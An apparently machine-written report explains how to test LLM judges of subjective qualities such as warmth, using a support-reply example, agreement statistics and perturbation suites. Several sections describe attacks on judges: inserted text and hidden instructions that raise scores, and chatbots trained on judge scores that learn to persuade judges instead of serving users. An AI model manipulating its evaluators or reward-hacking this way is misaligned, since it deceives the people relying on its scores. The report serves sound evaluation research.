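# Testing the robustness of LLM judges on subjective quality metrics

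## LLM judges, subjective metrics and what robustness means

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores a text, or picks the better of two, according to written instructions. Developers use judges to measure system performance, supply feedback for training and build datasets. A RAND report on automated graders describes a bottleneck in evaluating open-ended text, because simple automatic metrics are crude and human grading is expensive. A judge is cheaper than a panel of people and will score any quality someone can describe.

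Many of those qualities, such as warmth, coherence or helpfulness, have no answer key. A judge asked to rate warmth will return a number, but it is hard to tell whether that number is reliable.

### How a judge produces a score

Suppose an online shop wants to grade the messages its support staff send. A customer, Maya, has written to ask where her parcel is, when it will arrive and whether she can have her delivery fee back. The reply reads:

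> Hi Maya, I'm sorry your parcel is late, especially with your sister's birthday on Saturday. A sorting fault at our Leeds depot held it up for two days. It left the depot this morning and should reach you on Friday. I have refunded the £4.95 delivery fee. If it isn't with you by Friday evening, reply here and I'll send a replacement by courier. Tom

The shop has the judge score the reply from 1 to 5 on warmth, conciseness and completeness, using a rubric (the written criteria and score levels). For a 5 on warmth, the reply might have to show concern for this particular customer. For a 5 on conciseness, it might have to contain no unnecessary sentences, and for a 5 on completeness, it might have to answer every question and say what happens next.

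Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *MAWILE*, a workbench for auditing judges, break a configured judge into five parts: the model with its sampling settings, the prompt that explains how to carry out the judgment, the rubric, a harness that processes the model's raw answer, and the set of permitted verdicts. For Tom's reply the calculation runs:

score = parser(model(prompt, rubric, Maya's message, Tom's reply))

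People tend to name only the model when they describe a judge, but changing any of these parts produces a different judge. The rubric is the clearest example. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) looked at how researchers had set up judges to score fluency on SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries with human ratings. The original annotators compared five summaries at a time on a scale of 1 to 5. Later papers also called what they measured fluency, but they asked judges for scores from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 100, or for a choice between two summaries. One of those papers gave no definition of fluency, and another used its own.

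The parser extracts the verdict from the judge's reply. Under the default prompt in Inspect, the evaluation software of UK AISI (Britain's AI Security Institute), the judge is supposed to write "GRADE: C" or "GRADE: I", and a regular expression (a text-search pattern) pulls out the letter. The pipeline also needs a rule for when no valid verdict comes back. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), three judges assess each case independently, the software retries any failed request or invalid judgment for up to three attempts, and a fourth model settles disagreements. Such rules affect results, because a pipeline that records an unreadable verdict as a 1, for example, counts a parsing fault as a bad review.

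LLM judges give verdicts in several formats. A binary judge returns pass or fail, and an ordinal judge rates the text on a scale such as 1 to 5, where 4 is better than 3 but the steps may not be equal. Both are pointwise, meaning the judge sees one text alone. Microsoft's Azure graders include versions of each, one that returns pass or fail from a label and one that returns a number between 0 and 1. A pairwise judge reads two texts and chooses the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie.

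The formats can give different impressions of the same texts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two older OpenAI models judged 29 pairs of good answers, 50 times in each format. When the answers were scored separately, the average difference within a pair was only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Both judges still picked winners when the format required a choice. A pairwise win for Tom's reply over a colleague's may therefore reflect a difference too small to matter to any customer.

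### What makes a metric subjective

Here, a metric is subjective when scoring it takes judgment because there is no answer key. Readers can disagree about whether the line about the birthday makes Tom's reply warm or a little overfamiliar, but they can check whether the reply gives a delivery date.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call a rating task indeterminate when an item can have more than one correct rating. They trace variation in human ratings to differences in how people read the item, lapses of attention, and being forced to pick one option when several seem reasonable. They model the observed ratings as O = F(Eθ), where θ is the distribution of answers raters would endorse on a careful reading, E describes their lapses, and F describes how they choose when the form allows only one answer.

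F distorts the record more than it seems to. Suppose ten managers rate the warmth of Tom's reply. Five think only a 4 is reasonable, and the other five would accept a 4 or a 5. The record shows an even split if the second group all tick 5, but unanimity if they all tick 4, even though the managers' opinions are the same in both cases. A researcher who takes the majority answer as the truth doesn't learn that half the managers would have accepted either rating. Davani and colleagues argued in 2022 that majority voting can erase differences between annotators that are worth keeping, and *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) extends that argument to experts.

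A judge's error is different from this kind of disagreement. Chehbouni and colleagues draw on measurement theory, a framework used in the social sciences, to distinguish random error, which scatters repeated scores of the same item, from systematic error, which shifts scores in a consistent direction. If the managers split between 4 and 5, a judge that returns a 4 hasn't made an error. If it returns a 4 on one run and a 2 on the next, that is random error, because neither the reply nor the standard changed. A judge that scores every reply one point below every manager may be applying the rubric strictly or wrongly. Without an answer key, the shop can only decide which by going back to what it meant by warmth.

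### Four properties of a score

People may mean any of four things when they call a judge reliable, and a judge can have one of these properties but lack another.

Repeatability means that the same input gets the same score, so if Tom's reply earns a 4 for warmth today, it earns a 4 tomorrow. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), judges of AI-written clinical notes returned the same verdict on the same note across three runs 93.2% of the time. Yagubyan found less stability. On average, 13.6% of the pairwise verdicts on a question differed from that question's majority verdict. However, the pairs were deliberately close, and Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so the figure mixes run-to-run noise with sensitivity to position. The temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words, was also high. Setting it to zero reduced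 the inconsistency but didn't remove it.

Repeatability also varies with the metric. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), two judges gave steady scores for the coherence and consistency of summaries but very unsteady ones for fluency. Repeatable scores for completeness therefore don't show that a judge's scores for warmth are repeatable too.

A judge agrees with people when its scores match those of human raters, as when it and most of the managers give Tom's reply a 4. The raw match rate overstates this agreement because some matches happen by luck. If a manager and a judge each give a 4 to nine replies in ten and a 5 to the rest, with no connection between their choices, they will still agree on 82% of replies. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the raw match rate and p_e is the rate that luck alone would produce. Both are 82% for this manager and judge,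 so their kappa is zero. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot conversations. The judge with the highest kappa matched the human choice in 84.9% of comparisons, ties excluded, but its kappa was only 0.51.

Repeating a judgment and averaging the scores does not improve agreement when the error is systematic, because averaging reduces only random variation. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a pre-registered audit of essay scoring, found judges that were very self-consistent but each wrong in their own direction. Even the best judge beat the benchmark, the typical gap between two trained human raters, on only one of four essay sets.

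A judge is robust to irrelevant changes if its score stays the same when something unrelated to quality changes. For example, moving the fault from Leeds to Derby would not make the reply any warmer, so the warmth score should not change. A judge can be repeatable without being robust in this way, since one that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Norman and colleagues found two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with test-retest reliability above 0.95 and a strong bias toward answers in one position. Qwen chose the answer in its favoured position about 69% of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would choose each position equally often.

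Sensitivity to relevant changes is the counterpart of robustness. Deleting the sentence that promises delivery on Friday, for example, should lower the completeness score. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare a judge without this sensitivity to a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is unaffected by irrelevant disturbances. They measured both properties on scientific claims that might overstate their evidence, and found that judges were far better at ignoring irrelevant changes than at responding to relevant ones.

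Hassell and colleagues measured all four properties on the same judges. The table shows their results on MT-Bench, where judges scored conversations from 1 to 10 and the model Kimi K3 wrote the altered versions. The flip rate is the share of items whose verdict changes by more than an allowed amount. The repeat flip rate is the same measure when the judge rescores unmodified items.

| Judge | Agreement with the dataset's labels | Repeat flip rate | Flip rate after irrelevant changes | Deliberate damage detected |
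|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 53.6% | 3.2% | 5.7% | 65.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.0% | 4.0% | 12.2% | 68.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.6% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 53.0% |

Gemma, the smallest model, looks excellent in the two middle columns, but it agreed least with the labels and most often missed deliberate damage. A team that tested only for stability would have chosen it. Stability also doesn't carry over from one task to another. When Gemma chose between pairs of answers to search queries, it changed its choice on at most 0.4% of repeats but on 14% to 16% of items after irrelevant changes.

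### Invariance and directional tests

The last two columns come from perturbations, which are controlled changes to the text, prompt or rubric used to check whether the score responds as it should. An invariance test makes a change that should leave the score the same, while a directional test makes one that should move the score in a stated direction.

Both ideas come from *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced CheckList, a method for testing the behaviour of language models. The paper adapted the tests from metamorphic testing in software engineering, which checks how a program's outputs relate to one another when its inputs change. Its main example was software that classifies the sentiment of tweets to airlines. Swapping one place name for another should not affect the sentiment, but Google's commercial system changed its prediction in 20.8% of such cases.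 Adding a phrase such as "You are lame" should not make the predicted sentiment more positive, and the same system failed this test 34.6% of the time. Nobody had to label the tweets, because each test compares two predictions. This is a large advantage for subjective metrics. The shop can say that the reply without a delivery date is less complete than the original, and doesn't have to settle whether the original deserves a 4 or a 5.

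Small details of the pass mark and tolerance can change whether a system passes. The CheckList test that adds an insult fails a system only if the sentiment score rises, so a system that always gives the same answer would pass. This report uses a stricter definition, under which a directional test also fails if the score does not move. In one worked example, Hassell and colleagues count a one-point change as no change in invariance tests but count any drop as detection in directional tests. A one-point drop therefore passes either test, and some apparent detections may be ordinary variation between runs.

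Some items cannot support a directional test. For example, a reply that already scores 1 cannot score lower. In pairwise judging, the better of two texts may still be better after it is damaged, so Hassell and colleagues restrict directional tests to pointwise judges.

It is harder to decide which kind of test an edit belongs to, because that depends on the metric. Chen and colleagues give the example of register (how formal the wording is), which affects a claim's tone but not whether the claim fits its evidence. Cutting the birthday from Tom's apology is a directional test for warmth and an invariance test for completeness. MAWILE's built-in catalogue, which users can edit, lists changes of tone and length among the edits that should not affect a verdict. That is sensible for a judge of factual accuracy but wrong for a judge of warmth or conciseness.

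### Three views on testing a judge, and a separate question

One approach is to check the judge against human ratings. People score a sample of replies, and the shop trusts the judge as far as its scores match theirs. Chehbouni and colleagues note that early work validated judges mainly this way, but they object that the human ratings often rest on vague or inconsistent definitions.

Others prefer to test every judge with the same set of perturbations, whatever quality it scores. The results are comparable across judges and require no human labels, but an edit that matters to one metric can be wrongly treated as irrelevant.

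The remaining view is that each metric needs its own tests, using edits meant to change, for example, a text's warmth but not its completeness. These tests measure the quality in question more directly, but they require researchers to decide how every edit should affect every score and to have people confirm those decisions.

A judge can pass any of these tests and still return a worthless score because it received the wrong text. In *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026), the program that converted records of AI agents' work into text for the judge left out every tool call (the structured instruction by which an agent acts), and 53 of 60 steps reached the judge blank. An input contract, a set of written rules for what the judge's text must contain, is meant to prevent this. It requires checks on the pipeline, which tests of the judge can't replace.

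## The case for checking judges against human ratings

The warmth of a message depends on how people perceive it, unlike the temperature of a room, which a thermometer can measure correctly even if everyone in the room disagrees. If nearly every customer finds a reply cold, it is cold. On this view, people's ratings define the metric, so a judge that matches them is measuring the right thing.

The shop's managers don't agree with each other perfectly, though, so it would be unreasonable to expect a judge to agree with them perfectly. A fairer standard is for the judge to agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. The essay-scoring audit described earlier used this kind of standard.

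*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical test for whether a judge can replace a human rater. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have rated the same replies. The test sets Ana's ratings aside and checks whether hers or the judge's are closer to Ben's and Chloe's. It then repeats the comparison for Ben and for Chloe. The judge gets a small allowance, ε, because it costs less than a human rater, and a statistical correction limits the number of wins due to chance. If the judge beats at least half of the human raters, the test supports using it in place of one.

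That test needs the same people to rate every item, which few rating projects can arrange. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws a fixed number of human ratings for each, and replaces one of them with the judge's. The judge passes if agreement among the mixed ratings is no more than a set margin below agreement among the all-human ratings. About 100 items are often enough, so a small team could run the test.

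A standard based on human agreement is low when people disagree a lot. *Let the Results Speak* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the correlation between people's ratings of qualities such as empathy and emotional tone at about 0.45, and rejects validating a judge against a single group of raters for such qualities. A defender of human ratings can reply that the shop should compare the judge with the average of several readers. If 0.45 is the correlation between two individual readers and their differences are random, the average of five readers would correlate at about 0.80 with the average of another five. If the differences are not random, for instance because older customers prefer more formality, the average will hide a real division.

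### Three measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same score. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for the agreement expected by chance. Rank correlation measures how closely the raters agree on the order of the items. The usual version, Spearman's, replaces each score with its rank and correlates the ranks, so it is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for the reverse order.

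These measures can give very different results for the same judge. In this invented example, a manager and two judges rate the warmth of ten replies.

| Rater | Scores for replies 1 to 10 | Percent agreement with manager | Rank correlation | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 | | | |
| Strict judge | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 0% | 1.00 | −0.19 |
| Bland judge | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 4 | 70% | 0.00 | −0.11 |

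The strict judge never gives a reply the same score as the manager, but it ranks the replies in the same order. It would work well for finding the warmest reply but poorly for enforcing a minimum score of 4, since it would reject eight of the nine replies that the manager would accept. The bland judge agrees with the manager on seven of the ten replies, but only because both give so many 4s. Chance alone would produce 73% agreement, and the judge misses both replies that the manager singled out.

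Percent agreement also makes real judges look better than they are. Norman and colleagues found that it exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for all 21 judges they tested on MT-Bench. The gap depends on the labels as well as the judge. Qwen 3 8B matched 81.0% of the labels on MT-Bench and 82.9% on another benchmark, but its kappas were 0.41 and 0.62.

Norman and colleagues' figures suggest that the large gap comes from unbalanced labels, not from balanced ones as they claim. Their best judge's 84.9% agreement and kappa of 0.51 imply chance agreement of about 69%, whereas two equally common labels would give 50%. One label must have been much more common than the other, as with the manager's 4s.

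### An early test with Gemini

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of LLM-based Evaluations under Perturbations* (Chaudhary, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) reports an early check of this kind on Google's Gemini 1. The model scored 1,520 news summaries from the SummEval dataset and 660 chatbot responses from the USR dataset. Three experts had already rated each text.

The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that allows more than two raters. It is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. They calculated alpha for the three experts alone, then added Gemini as a fourth rater. If Gemini had rated like another expert, alpha would have stayed about the same.

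When Gemini worked from its own understanding of each term, alpha fell from 0.56 to 0.42 for the coherence of summaries and from 0.59 to −0.49 for fluency, but rose slightly for relevance, from 0.41 to 0.43. Supplying the dataset's definitions did not reliably help. It raised alpha from 0.21 to 0.42 for whether a chatbot response fitted its context, but lowered it to 0.29 for coherence.

A negative alpha doesn't necessarily mean that Gemini ranked the summaries in the wrong order. Alpha penalises a rater who uses a different part of the scale. The strict judge in the table above ranks the summaries perfectly but still gets an alpha of −0.06 if the steps between scores are treated as equal. Gemini was also fairly consistent across four styles of prompt, where its fluency scores had an alpha of 0.71, higher than the alpha between the experts.

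For the perturbation in the paper's title, the researchers falsely told Gemini in the prompt that a human expert had given the text a score from the opposite end of the scale. Alpha dropped below −0.40 on every metric, and only 3% of the relevance scores stayed the same. This is evidence that Gemini deferred to a supposed expert, but it doesn't show how Gemini would respond to a change in the text itself. Models have also improved greatly since then.

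### Checks in recent reports

AI developers now publish automated scores for traits as hard to define as warmth. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes character traits in its automated behavioral audit. The card's executive summary uses audit scores to rank the model above its predecessors on alignment, but gives no figure for how closely those scores match human ratings. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of the card for an earlier model, objects that the evaluators came largely from the same model family as the model they assessed. Agreement among them might therefore reflect shared assumptions, which a comparison with human ratings would help rule out.

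AISI revised an LLM monitor several times to reduce false alarms and evaluated it against a set of cases. The monitor looks for cheating in records of AI agents attempting cybersecurity tasks. However, cheating is easier to define than warmth because each task comes with rules about what the agent may do.

A closer parallel is *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a paper on how much chatbots flatter or give in to their users. The researchers developed and validated an eight-item questionnaire with human raters. They then had language models apply it to 838 conversations between people and chatbots, scoring each item from 1 to 5 with short examples of what the scores meant. To check the models' ratings, the researchers tested whether a highly sycophantic chatbot scored higher than a less sycophantic one. This test is a useful minimum, but a judge could pass it and still be unreliable on the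 milder differences between ordinary chatbots.

### Whether the human ratings are any good

Chehbouni and colleagues object that agreement with people establishes only convergent validity, meaning that a score correlates with another measure of the same quality. That is reassuring only if the other measure is valid too. Their complaint about vague and inconsistent definitions rests partly on a review of twenty years of human evaluation in text generation. They also cite evidence that correlations between judges and people can look artificially high when the people were unsure what rating to give.

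A judge may also measure the wrong quality. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research in which language models used their own definitions instead of the supplied ones and confused fluency with relevance. If warm replies also tend to be complete, a judge that measures completeness instead of warmth will still produce scores that correlate with the managers' warmth scores. Researchers also usually validate judges on public benchmarks, which may be in the judge's training data.

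Most of these complaints are about borrowed or careless ratings, which the shop can avoid by collecting its own. It can give the managers and the judge the same definition of warmth, use replies that have never been public, and measure how closely the managers agree with each other before using the judge. It can also have the managers rate completeness separately. If the judge's warmth scores follow the managers' completeness scores more closely than their warmth scores, the judge is measuring the wrong thing.

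### Labels that surface features can predict

Even carefully collected ratings may be easy to match for the wrong reasons. If managers usually prefer the longer of two replies, a program that only counts words will often agree with them. Chen and colleagues devised a test of how well such a program can match the ratings. The test examines the ratings themselves and doesn't involve a judge.

The researchers built simple predictors that could not assess the quality being judged. One used only the length of a text. Another used surface features such as punctuation, formatting, short strings of characters and the number of hedging words. A third was meant to identify how the text had been produced, for example which side of a pair it came from, since some datasets assign labels on that basis. The researchers trained these predictors on part of a label set and tested them on the rest, then repeated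 this with shuffled labels to measure how well the predictors would do by chance.

They then compared the best predictor with the level of agreement that people reach:

validation power = human agreement − agreement of the best surface predictor

Both terms are corrected for chance. If validation power is close to zero, a judge's agreement with the labels is uninformative, because a program that cannot assess quality would agree with them just as well.

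The surface predictors' results depend on whether they are given one text or two, because a rule such as "prefer the shorter text" requires a pair. On four public sets of paired comparisons, they correctly predicted 55% to 67% of the labels, compared with 50% for guessing. Chen and colleagues also tested a fifth set, HelpSteer2, which contains ratings of single responses, and found a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.07.

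| Label set | Origin of labels | Labels recovered from pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | Role in the pair | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Role in the pair | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | Role in the pair | 54.7% |

RewardBench limited the length of preferred answers to remove the advantage of long ones. This reversed the bias, so that choosing the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench did better by including each answer in three styles.

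MT-Bench matters most here because its labels are human votes. Its 67.4% is equivalent to a kappa of 0.35. If two people chose the same answer 80% of the time, and the two labels were equally common, their kappa would be 0.60. That would leave a gap of only 0.25 in which a judge could show that it had learned anything beyond surface form.

A supporter of human ratings can answer that a label may be correct even if surface patterns predict it. People may like longer answers because they contain more useful detail, and a judge of completeness should take that detail into account. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether MT-Bench's labels are flawed or people have preferences about length. The surface patterns also transferred poorly in the two cases where the researchers could train a predictor on one set and test it on another.

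So the ratings aren't discredited just because surface features predict them. But an agreement figure alone can't show whether the judge reads the replies or only counts their words, because either kind of judge could get a similar figure. The shop could report how often the best surface predictor agrees with the managers beside the judge's own figure, and then check whether the judge still agrees with them on pairs of replies of nearly equal length.

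### Agreement on one kind of text may not carry over

A judge that has matched people on one collection of texts may not match them on the next. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) studied safety judges, which decide whether a model has complied with a harmful request. Earlier studies had reported high agreement between such judges and people. The researchers collected 6,642 human-verified labels for responses from four models under five attack methods, then tested four judges on a balanced selection. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance.

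The judges' accuracy depended on which model had written the response, which attack had produced it and what kind of harm was involved. One judge correctly judged 45% of one model's responses to direct requests and 58% of another's. Consulting several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests they were nearly unanimous and still disagreed with people.

The near-chance result is not comparable with the earlier figures because the judges were tested on an unusually hard selection of responses. People labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals that any judge would get right. They considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 harmful (the paper swaps the two percentages). The result may also apply less to warmth judges, which rarely rate text that someone has optimised to get past a safety system.

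The finding still applies to the shop in a milder form. A judge that matched the managers on replies by human staff might do worse once a chatbot drafts the replies, or once staff learn which phrases earn high scores. The researchers discovered the safety judges' errors by asking people, which is a reason to collect new human ratings whenever the source of the text changes. If 100 items are enough for a test, repeating it is practical for the shop.

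### Reliability statistics that describe the texts

Human ratings cost money, and it is tempting to use a statistic that doesn't need them. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, examines several that come from classical test theory, the traditional mathematics of exam scores. One is the Kuder-Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, which measures whether the items on a test rank the test-takers consistently:

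KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σp_i(1 − p_i)/σ²)

For a judge with a checklist, K is the number of checklist items, p_i is the share of answers that satisfy item i, and σ² is the variance of the total scores. The formula has no term that isolates the judge's mistakes.

Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists. Because Zhu had constructed the answers, the correct verdicts were known. On the 180 answers with readable verdicts, KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. A perfect judge would therefore also have scored 0.52, so that figure can't be taken as a measure of this judge's reliability.

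KR-20 depends heavily on how much the answers differ. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, Zhu raised it from 0.01 to 0.68 just by widening the range of quality among the answers. Another statistic, the dependability index, is not the probability of a correct pass-or-fail decision, although it looks like one. With a pass mark of six items out of ten, the index was 0.52 even though the judge's decisions were right 90% of the time. Calculated from the correct verdicts instead of the judge's, it was still only 0.54.

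These results strengthen the case for human ratings in one respect. Zhu concludes that a claim about the judge itself requires either correct labels or an experiment that varies the judge's instructions, but varying the instructions can show only whether the judge is stable. Nobody can construct the correct answer for warmth in advance, so human ratings are the closest thing to correct labels.

Kappa and rank correlation also depend on how much the texts vary in quality, as the manager's long run of 4s showed, so a kappa of 0.5 on one set of replies may be a better result than 0.6 on another. Comparing the judge with the managers on the same replies largely avoids this problem, because a narrow range of quality makes agreement harder for the managers as well as the judge.

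Zhu also recommends reporting which way a judge errs and on which items. Haiku marked 10.4% of the points missing from an answer as present, but only 0.1% of those present as missing, and five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. A shop with a few hundred human ratings could do something similar for warmth by checking whether the judge scores replies higher than the managers do, and which kinds of reply they disagree on.

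## The case for one common stress test

The managers' ratings are of little use to another company, whose judge, rubric and texts will differ. A common set of perturbations could serve both companies.

The best argument for a common test is that some requirements apply whichever quality is being scored. A judge's verdict on warmth, coherence or helpfulness shouldn't change because of an extra blank line, the order of two answers, or a request for a high score in the text being judged. We can tell that a judge with these faults is unreliable without having to define warmth.

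A shared suite also makes judges comparable. Norman and colleagues measured the flip rate of 16 judges, meaning how often each changed its choice when two answers swapped places. On a harder benchmark than MT-Bench, the flip rate rose at least 2.4-fold for three judges but fell by about 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Comparing one judge's flip rate on MT-Bench with another's on different texts is therefore misleading.

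Keeping results comparable does limit what a suite can cover. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) gave seven judges the same prompt on six benchmarks and altered some answers, for example by padding them with irrelevant material. The researchers used an alteration only where the better answer stayed better, so some tests could not be run on some benchmarks. Swapping the order of the answers was the check they could use most widely.

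Reusing a suite is cheap. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, estimate that a full run of their suite, SAGE, takes 19,500 judgments, costs less than $7 and finishes within an hour. They estimate that the same work by people would cost about $82,000 and take about 100 days. At their assumed reading speed, that is how long one person would need if they read day and night.

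### When a model learns from the judge's scores

Suppose the shop trains a chatbot to draft replies, using the judge's warmth score as the reward. If the judge overrates exclamation marks, this might barely affect the scores it gives human staff. But the chatbot tries thousands of replies and learns to repeat whatever scores well, so its replies could soon be full of exclamation marks. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is when a judge's faults matter most.

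In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when chatbots are trained on LLM judges' scores in a controlled setting. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard, trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, and then used those judges to train chatbots. When a judge gave its score without reasoning first, the chatbots' scores from that judge kept rising, while their scores from the gold standard eventually fell. Larger judges delayed this decline but didn't prevent it.

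When the judge reasoned before scoring, the chatbots' gold-standard scores also rose. But when the researchers read the most successful chatbot's responses, they found that it had learned to write text that persuaded judges to approve of it instead of doing what users asked. They repeatedly changed the gold-standard judge's prompt, but this did not solve the problem. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which judged a public benchmark by comparing pairs of responses. On that benchmark, the chatbot, a small model, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons.

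A judge's agreement with the gold standard did not reveal whether chatbots could learn to exploit it. One judge scored without reasoning but had a rubric for each request. Its Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90 was slightly above the best reasoning judge's 0.89, but chatbots trained with it still learned to exploit it.

The strategy worked across judges, prompts and scoring formats, so a shared suite should include it. But a fixed suite covers only known faults, and training can uncover others. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tests which published weaknesses a model exploits when it trains against a given judge, so that developers can screen judges beforehand.

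The problem extends beyond subjective qualities. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that judges of maths answers are easy to exploit when developers use them as rewards without further tuning. The problem can also arise without training a model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a program for improving prompts found words that a judge favoured and rewrote a prompt so that every explanation contained them. This raised the score without improving the explanations.

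That paper also describes a judge whose developers had tuned it to agree with human labels. The judge matched 80% of the labels in the small sample used for tuning but only 51.9% in the full set. A large shared suite would make such overfitting easier to notice, at least until developers started tuning their judges to the suite.

### RobustJudge

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RobustJudge, which tests LLM judges when the writer of a text tries to manipulate them. It varies the task, the judge model, the judge's prompt, the attack and the defence. The eight tasks include translation, news summaries and maths problems. Some of the 15 attacks insert fixed text into an answer, while others search automatically for changes that raise its score. The attacker can alter only its own answer, not the judge's instructions.

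Each item pairs a good reference answer with a deliberately poor one, which the researchers checked by hand. A pointwise judge should give the poor answer a low score, and a pairwise judge should prefer the reference.

An altered answer might earn a higher score because it is actually better. To allow for this, RobustJudge measures the answer's quality separately before and after the attack. For translations and summaries, a program called BLEURT compares the answer's meaning with that of the reference. With a judge that scores from 1 to 10, the adjusted change is:

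adjusted change = (score after − score before)/10 − (quality after − quality before)

If an attack raises the judge's score from 3 to 6 and the quality measure from 0.40 to 0.45, the adjusted change is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25, so most of the increase counts as manipulation.

For pointwise judges, any adjusted change above zero counts as a successful attack, which is a very low threshold. For example, if the inserted text lowers the answer's quality measure by 0.02 and the judge's score stays the same, the adjusted change is +0.02 and the attack counts as successful. The formula also treats 0.1 on the quality measure as equivalent to one point from the judge. BLEURT had a correlation of 0.87 with human ratings of correctness, but a correlation can't establish that equivalence.

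For pairwise judges, the success rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge fails to choose the reference, counting both orders. This includes mistakes the judge would have made without an attack, so a judge that chose at random would have a rate of 50%.

The most effective attack on translations combined several techniques. It succeeded 94.6% of the time against pointwise judges and 51.1% against pairwise judges. A high pointwise success rate is less serious if the scores barely move. Across seven attacks, the average success rate against GPT-5 was 82.8%, but the average adjusted change was only 0.12, or just over one point out of 10. The gold-standard judge in the training study, gpt-oss-120b, did worse on both measures, at 92.1% and 0.26.

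The judge's prompt made a large difference. One attack on Mistral-7B succeeded in 37.5% of pairwise comparisons with one widely used prompt and 96.3% with another. Li and colleagues then improved the weaker prompt piece by piece, which cut the rate to 14.2%. A robustness figure for a model is therefore not very informative without its prompt.

Attack success also varied by task, with a pairwise rate of 69.6% for news summaries but between 28% and 31% for logic, maths and factual knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest that partly subjective criteria, such as fluency and relevance, make manipulation harder to distinguish from quality. That is plausible, but judges may also have preferred some of the poor summaries before the attacks.

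None of the eight defences solved the problem without a serious drawback. Splitting the text into unusual pieces before the judge read it reduced the attack success rate on translations to 16.8%, but preserved only 29.7% of the judge's normal performance. A separate model that looked for attacks reduced the rate to 27.3% and let through two-thirds of the harmless texts. Extra warnings in the judge's prompt did little harm but left the success rate at about 60%, no better than with no defence.

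RobustJudge would be harder to apply to warmth. The shop could easily test whether its judge obeys instructions hidden in a reply, but it has no independent measure of warmth to subtract from the change in score.

### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

Most faults in everyday scoring come from ordinary variation in the texts, which is the main concern of RAND's suite. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, describe software that writes altered versions of a set of texts and counts how often a judge gives them the expected score. If the shop used it to test a completeness judge on Tom's reply, the steps would be:

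1. Label flip: a model rewrites the reply so that it breaks the rubric, perhaps by ignoring Maya's request for a refund. The judge should change its verdict.
2. Layout changes: the software adds or removes blank lines, inserts extra spaces, or indents lines. The score should stay the same.
3. Paraphrase: a model changes the wording but keeps the meaning. The score should stay the same.
4. Length changes: a model writes a longer and a shorter version with the same facts. The completeness score should stay the same.
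5. Repeated calls: the judge scores several copies of the original reply.
6. Synthetic ordinal samples: a model writes new replies intended to earn each score from 1 to 5. Another model checks whether each one has hit its target, and the software tries again if it hasn't.
7. Human review: before the judge scores anything, a person can accept, edit or reject the altered replies.

The software can also edit records of AI agents at work, either to plant violations of the rubric or to correct them.

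Dev and colleagues tested four judges on four benchmarks. PERSUADE contains school students' essays with scores from 1 to 6. HarmBench and FORTRESS contain responses to harmful requests, and AgentHarm contains records of agents attempting harmful tasks. The judges gave binary verdicts on the last three. The table shows how often each judge gave the expected score, averaged across the tests. The percentage points in brackets are the standard deviation between tests, which the researchers use to measure volatility.

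| Judge | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Opus 4.5 on AgentHarm) | 37.3% (17.2) | 60.5% (11.1) | 69.4% (6.8) | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% (16.6) | 62.3% (14.9) | 70.0% (13.1) | 90.6% |
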